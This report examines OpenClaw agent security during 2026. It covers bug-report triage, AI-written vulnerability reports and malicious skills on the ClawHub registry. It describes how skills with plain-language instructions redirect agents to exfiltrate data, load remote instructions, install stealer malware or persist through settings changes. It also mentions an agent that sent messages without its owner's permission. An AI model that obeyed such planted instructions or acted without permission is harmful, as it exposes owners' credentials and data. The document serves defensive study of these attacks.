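OpenClaw's maintainers settle many disputes by pointing to SECURITY.md, which sets out the project's trust model. Steinberger calls it a triage tool, "not a magical sandbox". It lets a maintainer reject a report without arguing the same point again, though it doesn't stop any attack.

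The model assumes one trusted person per agent. Owners install OpenClaw to run commands, but some reporters file this ability as remote code execution, a serious class of flaw in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. The anonymous phone call is different because the caller gained a power the owner never gave them.

The same reasoning is harder to apply once an attacker has a stolen token. Steinberger includes "if I already have the token I can do bad things" among his examples of silly reports. He has a point, since a token is supposed to give its holder control. But tokens do leak, as CVE-2026-25253 showed, and the maintainers fixed CVE-2026-28466, which an attacker could exploit only with valid credentials. So two careful people could read the same file and disagree about whether a report is valid, and the share of valid reports depends partly on what the maintainers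 count as a vulnerability.

Many people also use OpenClaw in ways that don't fit the model. AISLE described companies connecting it to shared Slack workspaces, and Steinberger acknowledges that companies run it in production. He advises them to turn on sandboxing and give each group of people who trust one another its own agent and credentials, but someone who adds the agent to a group chat may never have read that advice.

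In *Agents of Chaos*, a widely reported paper from February 2026, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures", according to Steinberger. He objects that they gave the agents administrator powers and broad access to commands, switched off the guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if ordinary users would get the same setup. He says the paper now acknowledges that the guardrails were disabled, but the headlines about it were never changed.

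If the guardrails were off, the paper can't show how often an agent on default settings would fail. Steinberger's objection is weaker on sandboxing and command approval, because by default OpenClaw runs commands outside any sandbox and without asking for approval. In those two respects, the researchers' agents were close to what a new user gets.

The attacks show that such failures can happen to an agent with these settings, which matters to owners who loosen the restrictions because they find them irritating. But the test had 20 experts attacking six agents, so it is little help in estimating how likely these failures are in an ordinary household. Steinberger's reply also doesn't show that the guardrails would have stopped the attacks. The researchers could test this by repeating the attacks on default settings, then again with the sandbox on.

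Steinberger's point about sharing also doesn't cover prompt injection, which can reach an agent through its email even if the owner doesn't share the agent with anyone.

### curl stopped paying for reports

Many projects pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for each valid report. curl started one in April 2019. By 2025, people were using language models to write and submit reports that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. A false report took almost no effort to send and might earn a reward, but the maintainers had to investigate every report.

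In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would stop paying bug bounties on 31 January, as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project moved its reports from HackerOne, a commercial service, to GitHub at the same time. The move went badly because GitHub emailed the full text of each secret report, and the team had no way to discuss a report without the reporter seeing it. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

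Far fewer reports arrived in February, and Stenberg thought the change of address might partly explain the drop. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of his April post, the volume then doubled, and about 15% or 16% of reports were vulnerabilities. In May, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In October, curl had a stretch of about 10 new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026.

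The reports had also become much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring, and that every report in the last few months involved AI. Ending the bounty probably helped by driving away some people who only wanted money, but better models had also made it easier to find real flaws in curl. The maintainers ended up with more work, because they have to fix the flaw when a report is correct instead of only answering it.

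A report of a high-severity flaw led the curl team to bring its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the project had published only two flaws that serious since 2021. If the team had ignored AI-written reports, it would have left that flaw, or the 21 less serious ones, for someone else to find.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Anyone can now help judge a report, test a fix or look for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers can also read the report, which gives them slightly more time to exploit the flaw before a release. Stenberg accepts this because the key maintainers are close to their limit and the flaws "are not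 terrible".

OpenClaw would take a bigger risk than curl by copying this policy. Its flaws can be more serious than their modest ratings suggest, since two moderate gateway flaws combined into a serious one, and many of its users are slow to update. curl's maintainers have spent decades making their code hard to attack, and most of its remaining flaws require combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

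### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

AISLE's reports show how useful automated searching can be. It reported 15 of the flaws in OpenClaw's first 73 advisories, of which one was critical, nine were high severity and five were moderate. Vincent Koc reported the second most, with nine.

AISLE sells the tool and announced the results under a headline calling itself the top source of OpenClaw disclosures. The advisories are still good evidence, because the project's maintainers accepted the flaws as real. But AISLE doesn't say how many of its reports the maintainers rejected, so the 15 accepted reports don't show how much of their time the tool wasted.

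*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes 29 reports about curl that AISLE sent in late August. By 2 September they had produced six CVEs, a rough rate of one for every five reports. Days earlier, Stenberg had posted that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security had no further findings, so code can still have flaws when a tool finds nothing more.

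On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities if their maintainers sign up. According to KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the model writes the reports and nobody at Anthropic checks them before sending them. A curl maintainer enrolled curl at the end of October, and on 5 November the team received an email listing 45 vulnerabilities.

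Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's reports, 91% therefore identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Either figure could be cited as the share of AI reports that are real. The same distinction applies to OpenClaw's figures, since some of its 746 rejected reports may have described bugs worth fixing. The 11% might also have been higher a year earlier, before curl decided to stop treating the least likely dangers as vulnerabilities.

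The reports were long, and most of the fixes still needed human work. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs remained open. No user had complained about these problems, and some might never affect anyone. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### Findings are piling up faster than fixes

Anthropic built OSS Scanner because it had more findings than people to check them. Most came out of Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, last updated on 2 November:

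| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, after or without a check | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspicion the models produced, before anyone had sorted them. More than 31,000 of them have not been examined by any outside firm. The firms confirmed 94% of those they examined, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

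Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, sees the figures as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, while the number of findings grew by 11,813. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's count is too low because it covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report.

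*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives that larger figure as 421 in September. Maintainers therefore patched about 208 more flaws by November, not 15. Still, they have patched only about 12% of what Anthropic has reported to them, and the models produced more than 50 new candidates for every new patch.

Slow maintainers are only part of the explanation. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), so more than two thirds of its reports are less than six months old. Some maintainers will also have decided that a bug isn't worth fixing. Anthropic created some of the extra work itself by reporting the same bugs more than once, and in November it lowered its count of reports after finding many such duplicates.

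Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first, because it rates most flaws high or critical. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. OpenClaw's maintainers had the same trouble with the 109 reports marked critical.

People are fixing more flaws than before. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories from 2026 by late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw contributed more than any other project, but only 6% of the total. Most advisories come with a fix, so the rate of repair has probably risen sharply, but it hasn't risen as fast as the rate of discovery.

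Maintainers may soon have less time for each serious flaw as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A short deadline makes sense if attackers can find the same flaw with their own models. But a volunteer team that receives ten serious reports at once may have to publish some before it has a good fix.

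### Should the credit go to whoever fixes the flaw?

Steinberger complains that the security industry "rewards disclosure, not repair". He calls every CVE against OpenClaw a career trophy, and thinks finding and fixing a flaw should earn more credit than filing "the scariest GHSA title" (GitHub's advisory numbers start with GHSA). AISLE's announcement supports his complaint. The company ranked itself against other researchers by the number and severity of advisories, although it says it also helped fix the flaws.

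The case for his proposal has become stronger as flaws have become easier to find. Stenberg says that working out how to trigger a flaw used to be a complicated part of the reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two". It makes sense to reward repairs if they are much scarcer than reports.

However, an outsider's patch can create as much work as it saves. Stenberg found some of OSS Scanner's patches almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the report and write a fix themselves. The 1Password researchers found that AI-written patches can also be incomplete. If credit depended on patches, people would probably submit more of them just to get it, as they did when OpenClaw displayed badges for merged changes.

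Some people who report valuable findings also can't fix the flaws they find. A researcher may discover that a token gives its holder too much power, but only the maintainers can redesign the system around it. If careful private reports earned little credit, researchers would have less reason to spend weeks on such problems or to keep them private. Steinberger doesn't ask for reports to lose all credit. He says he would rather read a slightly broken report with a real reproduction than perfectly formatted slop.

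A better rule would credit people for doing work that maintainers would otherwise have to do. That could be a short reproduction that works the first time, a patch with a test that fails without it, or a careful review of somebody else's fix. Advisories can already credit people as reporters or analysts, so a project could also name those who wrote and checked the fix. Companies could compete on how many of their findings maintainers had fixed, which would give them a reason to report fewer trivial flaws and help with the serious ones.

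Credit matters less to a maintainer who has more work than time. AI can do some of the repairs, and Segal and colleagues found explicit signs of coding agents in fixes linked to 448 advisories. In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic would put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. The grants can fund patching known flaws, automating repairs and redesigning software to remove whole classes of flaw. Funding patches addresses the shortage of maintainers' time more directly than funding another scanner would, provided some of the money pays for people to check the patches.

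## What happened when anyone could publish a skill?

A malicious skill can work without any flaw in OpenClaw's code, and in early 2026 almost anyone could publish one on ClawHub. The registry required only a GitHub account at least one week old. *ClawHub*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, says this "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". An attacker could open an account and wait a week, or use an old one.

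### Harm without malicious code

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and data. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent using the open standard for skills at first sees only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions and runs any script they call for. The model sees what the script prints, but not its code.

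A skill that enters invoices into an accounting program could also tell the agent to send a copy of each one to a "backup service" whose address belongs to the skill's author. The agent can do this with its ordinary email tool, so the skill needs no malicious code. An antivirus program would find no match in its list of known malware, because the same instruction would be harmless if the agent's owner really used that backup service. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, calls such skills natural language malware and points out that people can write them without much technical knowledge.

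A skill may list the tools it needs, but the standard doesn't require a harness to restrict it to those tools. Claude Code takes the list into account, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. The owner's approval also lasts indefinitely and covers later versions of the skill, so an author can publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then change the instructions.

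Some skills load material from an outside address, so what they do can change after a reviewer approves them, even without an update. Moltbook's skill told agents to check the site regularly and download new instructions, which let whoever controlled the site redirect every agent that used the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside material that could change in this way, as did 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

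### The ClawHavoc campaign

The Chinese security company Antiy dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026, the day Clawdbot became Moltbot. It posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, seven accounts then published 386 malicious skills on 31 January, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. ClawHub checked the age of an account but evidently let it publish hundreds of skills in a day. With a limit of five a day, those seven accounts could have published only 35 that day. An attacker would have needed 78 accounts, each at least a week old, to publish all 386.

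Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) gave the campaign its name. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked each finding himself. The review found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly the same method.

Someone who wanted summaries of YouTube videos might find a skill called youtube-summarize-pro, with professional-looking documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section listed another program, often called openclaw-agent. Windows users were told to download a ZIP file and open it with a password printed beside the link. The password kept automatic scanners from inspecting the file's contents. Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal. Part of it was encoded, so they couldn't easily see that it fetched a program from the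 attacker's server.

The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, Telegram chats, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* notes that the skills themselves often looked clean. A skill only had to persuade the owner to install the "prerequisite", and even that was not always necessary, because an agent that runs commands without asking could install it by itself.

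The disguises suited OpenClaw's new users. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube tools and 28 as automatic updaters. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool. Antiy thinks confusion over the project's name changes also helped the attackers.

Six of Koi's 341 skills used other methods. Two could search Polymarket, but a command about 180 lines into the code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another, described as a weather tool, sent the owner's file of OpenClaw credentials to an outside address. A reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed all three.

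*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, and 569 came from just two accounts. The researchers started with public reports of attacks and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so the collection probably overrepresents known campaigns.

Only 12 of the 703 skills mainly attacked the agent's own instructions or goals. One of them, project-init, changed a settings file so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, which seems to contradict this low number. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two studies classified skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction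 outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which could include a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues gave each skill one main label and classified most fake prerequisites as malware delivery.

Neither Koi nor Antiy reports how many people ran the malware. On 5 February, Antiy found 60 packages from one attacker still on ClawHub, with 14,285 downloads in total. That total doesn't measure the number of victims, because publishers can inflate download figures and someone who downloaded a skill may never have followed the instructions to install the extra program.

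### Was it 341, 824 or 1,184?

| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 skills | 2,857 skills | 11.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 packages | Not given | Unknown |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 skills | Over 10,700 skills | At most 7.7% |

Antiy's count is the largest, though not the most recent. Antiy searched ClawHub's upload history, including skills that moderators had removed, and counted packages rather than skills, so three versions of one attacker's skill could count as three packages.

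Snyk's scan suggests that this happened often. It covered 3,984 skills, including all those ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, and found a critical problem in 534. The detectors caught 90% to 100% of the malicious skills Snyk's researchers had confirmed by hand. If ClawHub had hosted 1,184 separate malicious skills by that date, the detectors should have flagged over a thousand. Attackers may have added some in the next two days, but repeated versions probably explain much of the gap. Antiy's figure therefore can't be added to Koi's or turned into a share of ClawHub's skills. The attackers had published the skills themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" 1,184 skills, which could wrongly suggest that attackers took over other people's work.

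Between Koi's two counts, ClawHub gained about 7,840 skills and Koi found 483 more malicious ones, or roughly 6% of the growth. Because that rate was lower than the original 11.9%, the malicious share of all skills fell to 7.7% by mid-February, even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled. Moderators had more to remove, because attackers had been adding about 32 malicious skills a day. The true share was probably below 7.7%, since Koi's running total appears to include skills that ClawHub had already taken down.

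Other early estimates varied even more. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only 76 malicious skills, or 1.9%, but hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged.

A later study, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), found a much lower share of malicious skills. Its tool flagged 2,473 candidates among 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running them and reviewing the evidence by hand. That is just under 1% of the registry, though any malicious skills the tool missed would raise the figure.

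### A registry with few readers

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, according to Xiong and Zhang, an average increase of about 350 skills a day over 91 days. Reading each for 15 minutes would have taken 87 hours a day, the work of 11 people full time with no days off. Most of the growth probably came in the first month, at about three times the average pace, because the April snapshot in *From Instructions to Exploits* was already larger than Xiong and Zhang's June count.

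Users did little visible checking. In June, 77.86% of the listings had no stars or comments, and only 1.72% had a comment. Some people may have read these skills without leaving feedback, but later visitors had no way to learn what those readers had found.

Xiong and Zhang then searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of 12 kinds of privileged access, such as running commands, connecting to the internet or using credentials. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills. About 58% showed signs of running commands and 57% of using the network, while only 1.6% mentioned destructive actions. A web address or a block of shell commands was enough to count as a match, so a match doesn't prove that a skill uses that access. Most useful skills will mention at least one of the 12 kinds. If moderators had to review every skill with a match, they would still have about 54,700 to review.

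Reviewers could narrow the work further by starting with the most downloaded skills. The top 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of downloads, and the top 10% accounted for 47%. Reviewing the top 1% at 15 minutes each would take around 163 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks. This would protect many people if a popular skill became malicious. It would help less against a campaign like ClawHavoc, which spread malware across hundreds of new skills, and reviewers would have to review a skill again whenever its author changed it.

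ClawHub also became harder for outsiders to check during the study. The public archive of skill files went offline between March and June, and the site stopped showing the text of comments. Xiong and Zhang don't report why. ClawHub had a good reason not to keep serving malware from an archive, but Antiy, Snyk and Guo's team had all used old files to study skills that moderators had removed. Limiting access to approved researchers would have kept the malware from the public and allowed such studies to continue.

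### Three scanners that rarely agreed

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced on 2 February that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Later that month, ClawHub began scanning skills in partnership with VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

In the first version of the scheme, ClawHub made a digital fingerprint of each new skill and looked for it in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had no earlier analysis, ClawHub sent it the whole skill, and a language model examined the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw said when it announced the scheme that it was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions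 in plain language wouldn't match any virus signature.

By the time of Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot, ClawHub showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a static scanner that looks for risky patterns in the text and code, and a scanner based on a language model. All three had given a definite result for 61,990 skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%), meaning that at least one flagged the skill and at least one did not. All three flagged only 446 skills. The language-model scanner flagged 15,874 that the other two did not.

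*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 67,453 skills from 31 May. Only 0.69% were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. The scanner that reasons about instructions was SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, and others, including Vincent Koc, work for the OpenClaw Foundation.

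Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they look for different dangers. ClawHub uses a language model to reach a final verdict on each skill from the scanners' results and other information. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills finally judged "malicious", while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of those judged "suspicious". This fits their explanation, since VirusTotal mostly recognises harmful files and SkillSpector looks for excessive powers. But the verdicts can't be used to determine which scanner was right, because they depend on the model's judgment and partly on the scanners' own results. Xiong and Zhang argue that a small overlap between scanners' findings doesn't prove that the scanners complement one another.

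To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had people judge a sample of skills. They could use only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, which left 276 of the 61,990. From these they chose 180: 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience, independently labelled every skill without seeing the scanners' results. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed that 69 skills deserved a flag.

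A flag meant that the skill raised a definite concern and a person should review it, not that it was malicious. Since the sample deliberately included many flagged skills, Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276.

| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of concerning skills it flagged | Precision: share of its flags that were right | Specificity: share of acceptable skills it left alone |
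|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

The best scanner missed nearly 40% of the concerning skills. About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged should have been flagged.

These rates describe the pool of 276 skills, less than half a percent of those with three clear results. The pool isn't a random sample of ClawHub, because it includes only skills whose latest version was already in the March archive. Newer and recently updated skills could have quite different problems. The small sample also leaves wide margins of error, with the language-model scanner's sensitivity plausibly anywhere from 53% to 70%. The results show that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety, but 61% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of bad skills that scanning catches across the registry.

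### Why false alarms swamp the real ones

The pool also had an unusually high share of skills that should have been flagged, about 39% based on the rates in the table. In April, only about 1% of ClawHub's skills were confirmed as malicious. When so few skills are malicious, even a scanner that rarely misses one can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the Sentry Skill Scanner in its full mode caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones, or 23.4%. At those rates, in a hypothetical registry with 100 malicious skills and 9,900 harmless ones, it would flag about 98 of the malicious skills and 2,319 of the harmless ones. Moderators would have to check about 2,417 skills to find the 98, which would take about 600 hours at 15 minutes each.

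The same calculation for three more of the scanners they tested gives:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, out of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right | Share in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98 | 2,319 | 4% | 80.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% | 84.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% | 99.5% |

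The scanners are equally accurate in both cases, but their flags look much more reliable in the original test because about half of the skills there were malicious.

VirusTotal raised few false alarms partly because the harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, mainly because most of them delivered known malware. It caught a far smaller share of the full set, most of which the researchers had generated to cover many methods. Among the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly, it caught only 9.1%. VirusTotal suits the attacks that were common in early 2026, but attackers could avoid it by putting the harmful steps in a skill's instructions.

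Security scanners flag harmless skills because those skills often do the same things as malicious ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on a library for research agents, reports that some scanning rules repeatedly flagged skills for theft when they read their own access key and sent it to the service that had issued it. The paper also cites a large survey in which checking flagged skills against their source repositories cleared most of them. That check takes more work than a scan, but a moderator could do it before putting a warning on someone's skill.

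ClawHub blocked only the skills with a "malicious" verdict. On 31 May, Koc and colleagues counted 206 of these, and another 25,504 with a "suspicious" verdict. Blocking only the malicious skills avoids taking down thousands of useful ones. But suspicious skills made up 38% of the registry, and people who see a warning on more than a third of skills will probably start ignoring it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that later in the year, SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills analysed.

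### Appeals, reports and removals

Authors could ask ClawHub to scan a wrongly flagged skill again. In a post from around the end of April, OpenClaw said that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in the previous month, about 460 of which were appeals of this kind. That is around 15 appeals a day, and nearly two thirds of the closed issues. The appeals took up time that moderators could have spent looking for malicious skills.

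The appeals probably reveal only some of the mistakes. The 460 appeals equaled less than 2% of the number of skills marked suspicious a month later, and many authors may not have noticed the warning or cared enough to object. OpenClaw says all 460 were flagged by mistake, but doesn't explain how the team established this. Malicious authors can appeal too, and a second scan won't help if it repeats the first one's error. ClawHub also limits how many rescans an owner can request.

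Steinberger also added a reporting button to ClawHub in early February, and the site automatically hid a skill after several users had reported it. Each user could have up to 20 active reports. Users can report things that a scanner may miss, such as a "prerequisite" that asks for their password. But reporting depends on people looking closely at skills, and a publisher with a few spare accounts could use it to hide a competitor's skills. OpenClaw's rules allow moderators to restore hidden skills and ban people who abuse reporting.

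The rules had become more detailed by November. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, serious findings can put a publisher or skill on hold, which hides it from public view until someone resolves the case. ClawHub also checks daily for signs that publishers are abusing the registry. It sends an automatic warning if the signs are strong enough, and may act against the account if they persist. Watching publishers makes sense because two accounts were behind 81% of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. The account-age rule remained until at least July, but in a copy of the documentation from that month, OpenClaw no longer gave a number of days and asked only for an account "old enough to pass the upload gate".

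The malicious skills found in April had nearly all gone by the summer. *From Instructions to Exploits* could identify only 23 of the 627 on ClawHub on 15 July, and the registry had labelled 19 of those malicious and four suspicious. Every malicious skill from the two most active publishers had disappeared. The April and July data don't show how long each skill stayed available, or whether moderators or its publisher removed it. Removing a skill from a marketplace also leaves existing copies in place, as Li, Wu and colleagues point out, so anyone who had installed one of the other 604 would still have it unless they had deleted it.

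## How does security knowledge reach users?

Someone who installed a malicious skill in April, runs a version with a known flaw, or has a control page open to the internet needs to find out about the problem. OpenClaw is a free download, so its maintainers have no customer list to write to. Warnings reach users through advisories, documentation, security companies, news stories, forums and employers, but each of these channels misses many users.

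### Who reads what

Security advisories are the most exact warnings, but also the hardest to read. GitLab lists one for OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.9, in which a "crafted sessionId" can cause "path traversal" if the attacker can authenticate to the gateway. This means someone who already had the password could make OpenClaw read or write files outside the folder where it keeps conversations. A programmer can work that out and decide how much to worry, but an owner who set up the agent by following a video probably can't, and has no reason to open a vulnerability database.

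Documentation can reach users at a better time, because they may consult it while choosing their settings. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that the project advised owners of remote installations to connect through an encrypted tunnel instead of exposing the agent to the public internet. The installer also showed a stark warning about the risks. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security company Bitsight, Cruz thinks most people clicked through the warning to try the tool, but did not measure this. Many owners were following online influencers, who recommended renting a cloud server while telling viewers that there were "absolutely no guardrails".

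Security companies and journalists reach people who follow technology news. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) credit Snyk with one of the first public warnings, issued while the project was still called Clawdbot. But news reports can go out of date quickly. MITRE (2026) dates a researcher's discovery of hundreds of exposed control pages to 25 January. Zheng and colleagues cite a March investigation in which the journalist Brian Krebs still reported hundreds, although Censys had counted more than 21,000 by the end of January.

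Zheng and colleagues complain that most security research on OpenClaw addresses experts. They wrote a seven-step guide in plain language and a skill that applies many of the settings automatically. These would help a beginner who found them, but few beginners look for advice in research papers. The skill also requires them to trust an add-on from a stranger, a habit that most other security advice discourages.

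### A university passes on a warning

On 4 February 2026, the University of Toronto published a notice about CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that could expose the access token through a malicious link. The notice came five days after the fix became available on 30 January and one day after the news report it cites. That is quick for an institution that first has to hear about a flaw and decide whether it matters locally, but working attack code had apparently been public for six days by then.

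Most of the advice in the university's notice was sound. It told people to update, to replace their tokens and credentials if they had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version, and to use a separate browser profile for the control page. It also explained that keeping the gateway on one's own computer was no protection. However, the notice opened with general advice about attacks through npm, which was to turn off automatic downloads and review every npm package before applying it. OpenClaw is an npm package, so an owner who took that advice literally would have put off the update that the notice recommended further down.

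An employer can also look for the software instead of waiting for people to read a notice. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, pointed security teams to scripts that find OpenClaw on an organisation's machines. These scripts work on computers the employer manages. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) notes that a scan of a company's own internet addresses won't find an agent that an employee runs on a personal cloud account, even if the agent holds work passwords. People who use OpenClaw only at home have no security team to look for it.

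### What people told each other on Reddit

Many of these people ask for help on forums. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit communities about OpenClaw or closely related subjects, dated between January and July 2026. With the comments, they had 175,984 entries, too many to read, so they used two language models to find posts about security, with instructions that favoured including doubtful cases. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. Two people reviewed each one, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern.

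That is about one post in 150, so someone who reads these communities for tips will rarely come across a security report. The true number may be higher, and Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as minimums. They checked for missed reports by reading 200 random posts that both models had rejected, and none was relevant. But if 1.5% of all rejected posts were relevant, a sample of 200 would still contain none about one time in 20. Among roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that rate would mean about 360 missed reports, more than twice as many as the study found.

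They also checked 358 issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page that carried a security label, and kept 180. GitHub issues mostly described faults in the code, while Reddit posts more often described problems in someone's own setup. One owner's agent began sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another owner's agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. An early warning about "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways" also appeared on Reddit.

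The 162 posts had 1,787 comments, of which 315 recommended something specific. Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions in those comments and sorted them into seven groups. The numbers below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Advice | Share | Suggestions, about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may access | 27% | 147 | Give it a GitHub token that can only open pull requests |
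| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% | 92 | Run it in a Docker container with read-only access |
| Monitor what it does | 14% | 76 | Keep a record of its actions to check afterwards |
| Be careful with skills and plugins | 12% | 65 | Write your own skills |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | 54 | Keep real credentials out of experiments |
| Approve important actions | 10% | 54 | Have it ask before changing anything |
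| Restrict network access | 10% | 54 | Keep the gateway off the public internet |

A security professional would recommend much the same. But several of the suggestions, such as setting up a read-only container, are too technical for OpenClaw's newer users, some of whom have to ask what a terminal is.

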